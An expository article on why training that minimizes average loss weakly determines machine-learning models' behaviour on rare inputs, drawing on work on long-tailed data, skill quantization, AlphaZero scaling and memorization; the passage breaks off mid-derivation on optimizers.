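# How weakly training constrains AI behavior on rare inputs

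## How training weights each input by how often it occurs

Developers of machine-learning systems usually train a model to reduce its average error over a very large collection of examples. Each kind of example counts in proportion to how often it occurs, so a kind that makes up one millionth of the collection carries one millionth of the weight. Researchers disagree about how far such training determines what a model does on its rarest inputs. This matters in practice because a service that handles a hundred million requests a day will receive a one-in-a-million request about a hundred times a day. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that large-scale use turns low-probability events into eventual certainties.

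### The average that training lowers

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. An image classifier maps a picture to a label. A language model maps a stretch of text to a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). For each training example, another function, the loss, measures how far the model's output is from the correct one. Language models mostly use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01.

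Training repeats one operation many times. The software computes the gradient of the average loss on a batch of examples. The gradient is the direction of parameter change that would raise the loss fastest, so the software moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. The batches come from the training distribution, which is the set of inputs the developer trains the model on, along with how often each occurs.

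Now sort the inputs into kinds, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let pₖ be the share of kind k in the training distribution, and let Lₖ(θ) be the average loss on that kind when the parameters have the values θ. The expected loss is then

L(θ) = Σₖ pₖ Lₖ(θ)

and, since the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, the direction of each step carries the same weights:

∇L(θ) = Σₖ pₖ ∇Lₖ(θ)

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) write the training objective of a language model in this form, with prompts as the kinds and the frequency of each prompt as its weight. If a change to the parameters would lower the loss by 1 on a kind with a 10% share, it would lower the average by 0.1. The same improvement on a one-in-a-million kind would lower the average by 0.000001, so the pull on the parameters is 100,000 times weaker. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) call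 this gradient dilution in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of what such models know about rare subjects.

The formula holds for any way of sorting inputs into kinds, and it doesn't determine which way is right. Feldman (2019) points out in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that the groups that matter to a learning algorithm need not match any category people would name. The weights also don't always affect where training ends up. If a model could fit every kind as well as possible and training ran without limit, the best parameters would be the same whatever the (nonzero) frequencies. Frequency therefore matters when kinds compete for limited capacity or training time, or when training penalizes complicated solutions.

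Language models are usually trained with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of that parameter's past gradient sizes, so a parameter that only rare inputs affect can still move by steps of ordinary size. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024), a small language model made progress on rare words when trained with Adam, but little or none with plain gradient descent. Frequency still has an effect under Adam, though. The running average shrinks during the long gaps between appearances of a rare token, and *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) attributes a lasting bias in the model's probabilities for such tokens to this rescaling.

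### Where the frequencies come from

A modern language model goes through several kinds of training, and the shares pₖ have a different origin in each. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge text corpus. Developers edit web text heavily before training on it, so the frequencies differ from those of the web itself. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this process for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers began with 252.6 billion web documents. Filtering out spam, adult sites, repetitive pages and non-English text left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, so a page with a hundred copies on the web counts about once.

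The team then sorted the web text into 24 topics and trained many tiny trial models to find which proportions gave the best results on a set of tests. Those proportions were heavily weighted toward science and software. The team also repeated the best pages up to seven times. Web pages made up 76.1% of the final 5.93 trillion tokens, academic PDFs 13.6%, code 6.89%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%. Code had made up only about 1.5% of the pool they drew from.

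Ettinger and colleagues followed this stage with a shorter one of 100 billion tokens, where the developer's choices are even more evident. Synthetic mathematics text makes up about 19% of that mixture. To produce part of it, the team took the 7,500 training problems of a single mathematics benchmark and generated 100 similar problems from each. In this way, a developer can give a substantial share of the mixture to a kind of text that hardly exists on the web.

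Supervised fine-tuning is part of post-training, the phase in which developers shape how the model behaves. It uses the same loss as pretraining, but the examples are prompts paired with the answers the developer wants, and each kind of input is weighted by how often it occurs in the mixture the developer assembles. The mixture for the Olmo 3 models includes mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation. A developer worried about an unusual request can raise its share by writing a thousand examples of it.

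In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses to a prompt instead of training on fixed answers. A program or another model scores the responses, and training raises the probability of those that score well. The objective is the expected reward, which is again a sum weighted by frequency. The developer picks the prompts, but the model's current behavior determines which responses occur and, in a task with many steps, which situations arise. The frequencies therefore shift as the parameters change. If the model's current behavior never leads to a situation, that situation has a frequency of zero, however much the developer cares about it, and only a different prompt or more varied behavior from the model can raise that frequency.

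### Zipf's law and the long tail

Word counts approximately follow Zipf's law, in which the k-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k, so the second word is half as frequent as the first and the hundredth is a hundredth as frequent. Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez (2024), in *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora*, checked the law in six collections of English, Spanish and Turkish text, each of more than a billion words. It held approximately in all six up to a rank somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000, after which frequencies fell faster than it predicts. The fit is looser for single books. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, tested three versions of the law on more than 30,000 texts and found that one of them fitted over 40%. The law is best treated as a good description of only the overall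 shape of word frequencies.

Kinds of input that are each rare can together make up much of the data. Suppose there are 50,000 kinds of input whose frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly. The most common kind makes up about 9% of the data, and the top hundred together make up about 45%. The remaining 49,900 kinds make up more than half, although each accounts for less than 0.1%. Kinds below rank 1,000 still make up about a third, with less than 0.01% each. These many rare kinds are called the long tail.

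Kunstner and colleagues contrast this with the ordinary case of imbalance, in which 99% of the data belong to one class and 1% to another. There a model can ignore the small class with little effect on its average loss. A long tail has no such majority, so a model that failed on every rare kind of input would have a poor average as well. Any one rare kind has little effect on expected loss, but all of them together have a large one.

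How heavy the tail is depends on what one counts. Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues found that between 40% and 62% of the distinct words in each collection of text occurred exactly once. But in their English books, the 1.3 million words that occurred once make up only about 0.05% of the 2.6 billion words of running text. The tail can be heavier when inputs are divided into finer kinds. Feldman gives the example of bird photographs, which divide by species, angle, distance and background into a great many subpopulations, most of them rare. Facts about particular people or places probably divide in a similar way, and Kunstner and colleagues suggest that whole sentences, and the rules needed to understand a paragraph, may also have heavy tails.

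### When a rare kind is missing from the data

Training data are a finite sample, so a rare kind of input may be missing from them. If a kind has frequency p, then n independent examples all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very nearly e^(−pn). If p is one in a million, a million examples include the kind once on average, but there is about a 37% chance that they don't include it at all and another 37% chance that they include it exactly once. With three million examples the chance of absence drops to 5%, but if a thousand different kinds each have this frequency, about fifty of them will still be missing.

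The size of the training set therefore matters as much as the frequency. Olmo 3's pretraining mixture has about 3.87 billion documents, so a kind of document that makes up one in a million would appear nearly 4,000 times. The instruction data that the same team reused from an older fine-tuning set has 1.45 million documents, and an equally rare kind would be missing from it about 23% of the time. The 23% figure assumes that documents are drawn independently, but web pages on one subject come in clusters, so a rare subject is more likely to be either missing or present many times.

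The same arithmetic applies to an entire long-tailed distribution. Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds with Zipf frequencies, and about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. The formula above implies that roughly three quarters of the kinds do not appear at all, and that these missing kinds together hold about 17% of the distribution. The two figures agree because, as Alan Turing showed, the share of a sample made up of items that occur once is a good estimate of the probability that the next item will be new. Kalai and colleagues use that estimate in their account of why language models make up facts.

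### Rare inputs, unfamiliar inputs and rare failures

An out-of-distribution input is one whose share of the training distribution is exactly zero. It adds nothing to the expected loss, and more data from the same source would not change that. A rare input has a small positive share, so a large enough sample will contain it. If a particular sample happens to lack it, the input still belongs to the distribution, but no gradient step depended on it.

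In practice, whether an input counts as rare or as outside the training distribution depends on how inputs are sorted into kinds. Almost any thirty-word prompt belongs to a familiar kind, even though its exact wording is new. Kalai and colleagues give the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier as an example of a prompt outside the distribution, but they describe it only as unlikely to occur in the training data. Developers also move the boundary when they filter data. The Olmo 3 filters discarded web pages in languages other than English, which reduced kinds of text that are common on the web to a share close to zero.

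A rare failure is a different thing from a rare input. Let qₖ be the share of kind k among the inputs that a model receives in use, and let fₖ be the probability that the model fails on an input of that kind. The overall failure rate is

F = Σₖ qₖ fₖ

and a term in this sum can be small because qₖ is small, because fₖ is small, or both. Suppose that a model fails half the time on a kind of request that makes up one in a million. That contributes five failures in ten million requests. Suppose instead that it fails five times in a million on a kind that makes up a tenth of all requests. That also contributes five in ten million. A test that reports only the total cannot tell these cases apart, although they call for different remedies. More examples of the rare request might well cure the former, whereas in the latter the training data already contain the common request in abundance.

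The shares in this sum come from use, and they can differ a good deal from the shares in training. A kind of input that was rare in the corpus may become common when a company builds a product around it, or when an attacker finds that it works and sends it on purpose. The sum also counts every failure equally, so it is a poor guide in high-stakes decisions, where a single error can do irreversible harm.

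### Where researchers disagree

The weak-constraint claim is that training on expected loss does little to determine what a model does on rare inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* attributes very bad outputs on a small subset of these inputs to the averaging objective. Feldman's work supports the opposite expectation, that large networks learn rare examples by memorizing them individually, and must do so to approach the best possible accuracy on long-tailed data. Others hold that behavior on rare inputs follows from behavior on common ones. Along these lines, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicts that an input's own probability will matter less on tasks where networks can generalize across inputs.

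These views differ on four questions. Are current language models still less accurate on subjects that are rarer in the training data? Does giving rare inputs more weight change the finished model, or only how fast training reaches it? Are the conversations where an error would do the most harm rare in the data at all, given how much of that data developers choose? Can anyone estimate the rate of a rare failure before it has happened?

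## The case that training barely constrains behavior on rare inputs

The claim that training barely constrains behavior on rare inputs holds only when capacity, data or training time is too limited. The argument for it is that real training usually has too little of at least one of these, and that performance on rare inputs then degrades first.

### When frequency makes no difference

Suppose that some setting of the parameters, θ*, gives the lowest possible loss on every kind of input at once. For any other setting θ, the difference in expected loss is

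L(θ) − L(θ*) = Σₖ pₖ [Lₖ(θ) − Lₖ(θ*)]

No setting does better than θ* on any kind, so every bracket is zero or positive, and the sum is zero only if the bracket is zero for every kind with a nonzero share. Any setting that minimizes the average therefore also gives the best answer on every kind that occurs, however small its share. Under the cross-entropy loss, the best answer to a prompt is the true probability of each next token. If "yes" follows a certain prompt 70% of the time, the ideal model gives it a probability of 0.7 whether the prompt makes up a tenth of the data or a billionth.

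Real training can depart from this ideal in several ways. The model may be too small to fit every kind of input well. The developer may penalize large parameter values, and this penalty does not shrink when an input is rare. Training may stop before the parameters have settled. The training set may also contain too few examples of a kind to show the right answer.

The shortage of examples is the easiest of these to quantify. A model that exactly matched four examples of the prompt above would give "yes" a probability that is typically off by about 0.23, compared with about 0.007 for 4,000 examples. Olmo 3's pretraining mixture contains about 4,000 documents of a one-in-a-million kind and about four of a one-in-a-billion kind. So, at least in pretraining, sampling error is a serious problem only for extremely rare kinds of document. The other shortages can affect kinds that are much more common.

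### A rare kind that conflicts with common ones

Suppose that a single parameter t sets how confidently a model answers questions. The right value is 1 for ordinary questions and 0 for a rare kind of trick question, which makes up a share ε of the data. With squared error as the loss, the expected loss is

(1 − ε)(t − 1)² + εt²

and it is lowest at t = 1 − ε. If one question in a thousand is a trick question, the best value of t is 0.999. The squared error is then 0.000001 on ordinary questions and 0.998 on trick questions, almost as bad as if the trick questions had never been in the data. Setting t to 0.5 would cut the error on trick questions to 0.25, but it would also make the expected loss 250 times as large.

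A larger model could have room for both answers. Hold t at 1, and add a separate parameter f that acts only on trick questions and lowers the model's confidence there from 1 to 1 − f. At f = 1 the model handles trick questions perfectly. Now add a penalty cf² on the size of the new parameter, where c sets the strength of the penalty. The part of the objective that depends on f is

ε(1 − f)² + cf²

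and it is lowest at f = ε/(ε + c).

| Penalty c | Best f when ε = 0.001 | Best f when ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 0.00001 | 0.99 | 0.09 |

How much of the correction the model makes depends only on the ratio of ε, the rare kind's share of questions, to c, the penalty. The model makes almost the whole correction when ε is much larger than c, and almost none of it when ε is much smaller. A penalty of 0.00001 barely affects the correction for a kind of question that makes up one in a thousand, but it blocks about nine tenths of the correction for a kind that makes up one in a million. A model with room for the right answer may therefore still fail to learn it if the penalty for using that room is large relative to how often the question appears.

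Limited training time has a similar effect even without a penalty. Under plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, each step closes a fraction 0.2ε of the gap between f and 1. Getting halfway to the target takes about three steps for a parameter that every input uses, about 3,500 steps when ε = 0.001, and about 3.5 million when ε = 0.000001. Adam can shorten these delays considerably.

Under the cross-entropy loss, a very wrong answer on a rare input can't make up for its rarity by producing a proportionally larger gradient. A language model computes a raw score for every possible token and then converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is q − 1, where q is the probability the model gave that token, so its size never exceeds 1. If q falls from 0.01 to 0.000001, the loss triples from 4.6 to 13.8, but the size of the gradient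 only rises from 0.99 to 0.999999. With squared error, the gradient grows in proportion to the error, so an input that is a thousand times rarer contributes as much to the total gradient if its error is a thousand times larger.

A kind of input that makes up one in a thousand training examples can contribute at most 0.001 to the average gradient on any one score. If common inputs push the same score the other way, an average error of a tenth of a percentage point on those inputs is enough to cancel the rare kind's pull. Suppose one probability has to serve both common questions and trick questions, and trick questions are a share ε of the total. The loss is then lowest when the common answer gets probability 1 − ε and the right answer to a trick question gets only ε.

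This bound applies to the model's outputs and doesn't determine how much the parameters move. The same output gradient can move the parameters more for some inputs than for others. The gradient from common inputs also shrinks as the model learns them, so rare inputs contribute a larger share of the gradient that remains. Whether that is enough to constrain behavior on rare inputs depends on how much the model still has to learn about common ones, which depends on its size.

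### How little a rare rule improves the average

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, treat learning as compression. A model that predicts data well can encode them in fewer bits, so a drop in loss is a saving in bits. Under one of their propositions, if data divide into separate kinds and a model learns a rule that saves Δ bits per example on a kind that makes up a share s of the data, the expected loss falls by only about s·Δ bits per example.

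The proposition follows from taking an average, and Donoway and colleagues describe their toy models as conceptual illustrations, not rigorous accounts of neural networks. But in practice, a developer who watches the average loss on a test set will see almost the same number whether or not the model has learned the rule.

The rule may also make the model longer to describe. Donoway and colleagues draw on the minimum description length principle, under which the best model minimizes the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data with its help. Suppose a rule takes B bits to describe, applies to a fraction s of examples, and saves Δ bits on each of them. In a training set of n examples, the rule shortens the total description only if nsΔ is greater than B. A 100-bit rule that applies to one example in a million and saves one bit each time shortens the total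 only if there are more than 100 million examples.

Describing a rule takes a fixed number of bits, while the number of bits it saves in encoding the data grows with the dataset, so a large enough training set would justify any rule that helps at all. This calculation is only an analogy for neural networks, because developers don't train them by explicitly minimizing description length. But it shows why a rule that applies too rarely to be worth learning from one dataset can be worth learning from a larger one.

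### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this trade-off into a general theory of what networks learn and in what order. They wanted to explain why a large model's average loss falls smoothly, as a power law, when developers add parameters or data, while particular abilities can appear quite suddenly. They hypothesized that prediction depends on many separate skills, which they call quanta, such as knowing a single fact or continuing a numbered list. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns skills in order of how much they reduce the loss. In the simplest version of the theory, this means the most frequently useful skills come first.

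Number the skills k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, from the most used to the least used, and suppose that each example depends on one skill. The theory assumes that the share of examples that use skill k follows a power law:

pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive number, and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. Let b be the average loss on examples whose skill the network lacks, and let a be the loss once it has learned the skill. A network with the first n skills then has an expected loss of

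Lₙ = a + (b − a) Σ pₖ, summed over k > n

The sum of k^−(α+1) over all k greater than n is close to n^−α/α, so

Lₙ ≈ a + [(b − a) / (αζ(α+1))] · n^−α

The part of the loss that further learning could remove falls as n^−α. It falls smoothly, even though the model learns each skill abruptly, because the loss averages over a very large number of small jumps.

Network size, data, or training time can limit n, the number of skills a network learns. If each skill takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for about N/C skills, and the removable loss falls as N^−α. If a network needs at least τ examples to learn a skill, the last skill it learns from D examples is the one for which D·pₙ = τ. This makes n proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), so the removable loss falls as D^−(α/(α+1)). If learning skill k takes a number of training steps proportional to 1/pₖ, limited training time leads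 to the same exponent as limited data.

With α = 0.4, skill 100 is about 630 times rarer than skill 1 (100^1.4 ≈ 630), so the theory predicts that it takes about 630 times as many training steps to learn. Halving the removable loss takes about 5.7 times as many parameters or about 11 times as much data. A network that had learned only the first hundred skills would lack the skills that about 13% of examples depend on, although each missing skill covers well under a tenth of a percent of examples.

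The strongest form of the weak-constraint claim is that when a skill is rare enough in training, examples of it have no lasting effect, and the network handles them with whatever skills it learned for other purposes. This threshold applies to how common the skill is, not the input, and an unusual input may depend entirely on common skills.

Because of the threshold τ, rare skills need more data in this theory than in an earlier model by Marcus Hutter, which Michaud and colleagues compare with their own. In Hutter's model, a single occurrence is enough for learning. With a threshold of 100 occurrences, a one-in-a-million skill would need 100 million examples. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the same argument to predict how model size and data jointly affect the loss, and it counts only distinct text toward the threshold. If that is right, repeating the same pages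 does not bring a rare skill closer to the threshold.

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. The input has 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, followed by 100 random bits. The active control bit selects three of the random bits, and the network must report whether their sum is odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies follow the power law with α = 0.4. In a batch of 20,000 examples, the most common subtask comes up about 6,900 times, the hundredth about 11 times and the last about once.

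Small networks with a single hidden layer learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, although their random starting parameters also seemed to have some influence on which ones they learned. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, while the average over all subtasks fell smoothly. Networks learned more subtasks when they were larger or trained on larger datasets.

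Rare subtasks were delayed less than the theory had predicted. Learning time grew as frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1, so the hundredth subtask would take about 185 times as long as the first instead of 630 times. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with three of the same authors, found a much shorter delay in a simpler case, where a network was trained with Adam on two parity tasks, one of which came up a tenth as often as the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, but progress on it became rapid only after the network had finished learning the common one. The order of learning therefore seems to be a more robust prediction than the length of the delay.

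### Common positions in board games

Board games allow a test outside artificial problems because positions recur exactly and a conventional program can compute the correct result of each one. AlphaZero learns games by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates whether a position will end in a win, a draw or a loss, and it chooses a move by using those estimates to search through possible future moves. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, studied AlphaZero agents of many sizes on Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and Checkers. When positions in the agents' games were ranked from most to least common, their frequencies approximately followed Zipf's law, with exponents between about 0.75 and 1.05.

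In Connect Four, with positions ranked from most to least common, the error in the network's estimates rose steadily with rank, even though the rarer positions are easier. Common positions come early, with most of the game still to play, and the time a conventional solver needs falls exponentially with rank. Neumann and Gros conclude that the agents optimize positions in descending order of frequency. Difficulty for a solver is not quite the same as difficulty for a neural network, but solver difficulty falls so sharply with rank that frequency is the more plausible explanation for the errors. The error rose gradually, without the sharp step that the quantization model implies, probably because positions share features and are not independent skills.

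In Oware and Checkers, agents became stronger as their networks grew to a certain size, then weaker as the networks grew further. Players in both games gradually remove pieces from the board, so games that started very differently end in the same few near-empty positions. Oware has only 1,728 possible positions with three seeds left, ignoring the score. Even a search without guidance from the network could find the right move in such endgames. Openings largely decide the game. In Oware, the larger agents had lower error on endgames but higher error on openings. Neumann and Gros show this split only for Oware, because the change from openings to endgames in Checkers is too gradual for the same analysis.

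The study is inconsistent about whether the Oware openings are common or rare. Its main text describes them as the most frequent positions, but the caption to the graph of these errors calls early-game positions "less-frequent". The ranks in an appendix support the main text. Every position ranked above 100th in frequency is an opening, while from rank 164 on, endgames make up more than 80% of positions. A typical opening is therefore more common than a typical endgame. The caption makes sense only as a description of the lower ranks, where endgames far outnumber openings.

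The quantization model predicts that a larger network will add rarer skills while keeping the common ones. In Oware, the larger networks learned the less common endgames but got worse at the most common openings, so the result is not a simple case of training neglecting rare inputs.

Neumann and Gros suspect the cause is that the correct answers change during training. The result of an opening depends on how well both players go on to play, so its target value shifts as the agent improves, whereas the result of an endgame is nearly fixed. For the largest Oware agent, the error on openings fell at first and then rose again late in training, which is consistent with the network forgetting what it had learned. Neumann and Gros call this mechanism hypothetical and note that removing all late positions from the training data does not solve the problem.

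This kind of forgetting has no direct counterpart in pretraining, where the next token in a document does not change. It more closely resembles reinforcement learning, where a language model's own behavior changes what it encounters. The Oware agents also show that an input's weight in the loss need not match its importance. Together, the trivial endgames can add more to the average error than the openings that decide the game. This mismatch matters most in high-stakes decisions.

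### Evidence from language models

Michaud and colleagues also looked for separate skills in Pythia, a set of openly available language models of different sizes trained on the same data. Across the first six sizes, the average loss fell roughly as a power law in the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.083. If the theory is right, the kth most common skill should have a frequency proportional to k to the power −1.083. To check this, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those with similar loss gradients. Similar gradients suggest that the model used the same internal machinery to predict the tokens. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24.

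This is weak support. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty in the slope at 0.2 or more, and their method gave about −1.1 on their parity problem, where the true slope was −1.4. The groups came entirely from tokens that a small model already predicted well, so they give no direct evidence about the skills it had failed to learn. Predictions of most individual tokens also improved at several model sizes rather than all at once. The theory can account for this if most predictions draw on many skills, but Michaud and colleagues concede that gradual learning could be a simpler explanation. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

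*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for stepwise learning. The researchers carried out more than 110 pretraining runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text, and tracked the loss on individual validation tokens. Typically a token's loss stayed high, dropped over a fairly short period and then leveled off. The drops had similar shapes, and a given token's loss dropped at similar times in runs with different random seeds. Many drops came early, and progressively fewer came later. Using only the distribution of these times and the typical shape of a drop, the researchers could closely reconstruct how fast the average loss fell.

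The study is less informative about why models learn to predict some tokens late in training. Learning times were consistent with token frequency, but also with the type of text and with how much of the preceding context a prediction required. A model may learn a token late because its pattern is rare or because its pattern is complicated, and ordinary text does not separate these two explanations.

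The power law in the average loss can't separate them either, because a theory that doesn't use a list of skills can account for the same curve. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the exponent for data from measurements of how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more of the preceding text, and how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance. If γ and β are the exponents of those two declines, the predicted exponent is γ/(2β).

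Another difficulty is that skills may depend on one another. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticizes the quantization model for treating skills as independent additions, and Michaud and colleagues had acknowledged that a hierarchy of skills might be more realistic. A model can't learn a procedure that combines two others before it learns those two, however common the combination is. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews evidence that language models learn component tasks before composite ones and that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill. So frequency is only one influence on the order of learning, and more examples of a rare kind may help little while the model lacks a skill they require.

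The most direct test controls frequency and leaves everything else the same. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) begins with a simplified network that must represent many tasks with a limited number of internal features. It proves that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the greatest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's strength, meaning how much of the task the feature accounts for. Suppose the strengths within each task fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, one task makes up half the data, and another makes up a thousandth. The network will then learn 22 features of the common task before it learns the first feature of the rare one. It keeps a rare feature only if that feature's utility exceeds that of the least useful common feature it would otherwise keep.

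According to this result, learning rare inputs competes with learning fine details of common ones. In simulations with 32 tasks, narrow networks did badly on the rare tasks, and training for up to ten times as long did not improve the loss. Rare examples did change these networks, but further training on common tasks erased the change before the next rare examples arrived. Wider networks kept part of what they had learned from rare examples and built on it.

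Huang and colleagues then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two invented tasks, one comparison and one arithmetic. Both tasks were written with random tokens so that they were unlikely to occur in the text already. The researchers varied how often the tasks appeared, from about a thousand examples per batch to one example every ten batches. They left half of the 10,000 possible examples of each task out of training so that they could distinguish learning the task from memorizing the examples.

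The models learned the most frequent tasks first, and only the larger models learned the rarer ones. At the same overall frequency, the comparison task had a higher loss when its examples came in widely separated clusters. The gradients were consistent with the explanation from the simplified network. In a model with 20 million parameters, the gradients from ordinary text often overlapped with the direction that would have improved the comparison task, while in a model with 1 billion parameters the overlap was close to zero.

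This is the strongest evidence for the weak-constraint claim, because Huang and colleagues set the frequencies themselves and a model of the right size could learn the tasks. It also ties the claim to model size, since models that fail on a task at one size can learn it at a larger size from exactly the same data. Today's leading models are probably much larger than 4 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues did not test models on that scale. They also did not test extreme frequencies, since they chose frequencies close to those of tasks that such models learn in ordinary pretraining.

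## The case that large networks learn rare examples anyway

In the quantization model, a network needs a minimum number of examples before it learns a skill, so a kind of input that appears only once has no lasting effect. But large image classifiers typically fit 95% to 100% of their training examples, including mislabeled pictures and pictures that show nothing recognizable, even when they get only 50% to 80% of new images right. Feldman argues that fitting such pictures is often the best strategy, because of the rarest examples, whereas the traditional view is that it is a mistake, because it makes the model more complicated and doesn't help with new inputs.

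### Why accuracy can depend on examples seen once

Feldman defines memorization by comparing two probabilities. One is the probability that a model trained on the full dataset gives example i its recorded label. The other is the same probability when example i is left out:

mem(i) = Pr[correct on i, trained with i] − Pr[correct on i, trained without i]

A typical photograph of a cat scores close to 0, because a model can learn to classify it from the other cat photographs. An example scores close to 1 if the model gets it right only when that example was in its training data.

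Suppose the data contain many kinds of input, and the correct label for one kind can't be worked out from the others. If a training set of n examples contains exactly one of a certain kind, that kind may have a frequency of around 1/n, in which case similar inputs will probably turn up again and memorizing the label will help. Or it may be an outlier, so rare that memorizing the label gains almost nothing. One example isn't enough to tell which is the case, so an algorithm that doesn't memorize outliers will also fail to memorize the useful examples.

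Feldman calculates what this costs. A kind with frequency α appears exactly once among n examples with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. The average frequency of the kinds that appear once is therefore

τ = Σ α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ / Σ α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹

where the sums run over all kinds. Each such example that an algorithm fails to fit adds at least τ, on average, to its error on new inputs. In the earlier case of 50,000 examples from 50,000 kinds with Zipf frequencies, τ is about 0.47/n, or one in 106,000. That is tiny, but it applies to each of the roughly 8,500 examples that are the only one of their kind. If there are ten equally common labels, an algorithm that guesses on all 8,500 will have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable, which is about 15%.

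Most of this benefit comes from a minority of the memorized examples. By the same arithmetic, nearly half of the examples seen once belong to kinds rarer than one in 200,000, and fitting them accounts for only about 15% of the benefit. The argument also applies to mislabeled examples, as long as the recorded label is still more likely to be right than any other. Memorizing a wrong label can do harm if there are plenty of correctly labeled examples of the same kind. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, also warns that memorization can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong.

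The theory assumes that the labels of rare kinds can't be inferred from common kinds, and that fitting one example improves predictions on other inputs of the same kind, which Feldman calls coupling. He shows that coupling holds for some linear classifiers and argues that it is likely for deep networks. Even if both assumptions hold, the theory only establishes what an algorithm must do to be accurate, so experiments are needed to test whether real networks do it.

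### Removing the memorized examples

Computing these scores directly would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated them with far fewer runs. They trained 2,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 categories, and MNIST, which has handwritten digits. Each classifier trained on a random 70% of the images, so about 30% of the classifiers never trained on any given image. They estimated an image's memorization score by comparing the classifiers that had trained on it with those that hadn't. They made the same comparison on test images to estimate the influence of each training image on each test image.

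About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, modestly more than the 2.6 points lost from removing the same number at random. The memorized images were a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabeled examples.

A second experiment tested the theory more directly. If memorization works as Feldman describes, the model should get many test images right, each largely because of one particular training image. In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs of training and test images in which the model memorized the training image and that image raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs included 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of these were paired with only one training image.

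They then retrained the network without the memorized training images in these pairs, which made up at most 2% of the training set. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of the drop came from the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from about 72% to 45%. This is strong evidence that a single example among 50,000 can determine what a network does on similar inputs.

Some of the effect comes from how people collected the images. Influence scores above 0.4 almost always involved near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and CIFAR-100 contains many of these. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and in those pairs the images usually looked very similar without coming from the same series. Memorization also extended beyond the network's last layer. When Feldman and Zhang kept a trained network's features fixed and retrained only its last layer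 on the random subsets, 38 training images had a memorization score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network.

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first test of the theory on language tasks, and the 2025 survey counts it as further support. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. These results concern what a network has learned by the end of training. How quickly it learns rare examples depends partly on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes.

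### How the optimizer changes the speed of learning

As the trick-question example showed, plain gradient descent learns a rare kind slowly even when that kind has a parameter to itself. Kunstner and colleagues use a similar problem to compare optimizers. Each class k, which in a language model would be one possible next token, has a frequency pₖ, its own parameter wₖ and a loss of ½wₖ², so the best value of every parameter is zero. With a step size of a, gradient descent multiplies wₖ by 1 − apₖ at every step, so after s steps

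wₖ(s) = (1 − apₖ)ˢ wₖ(0)

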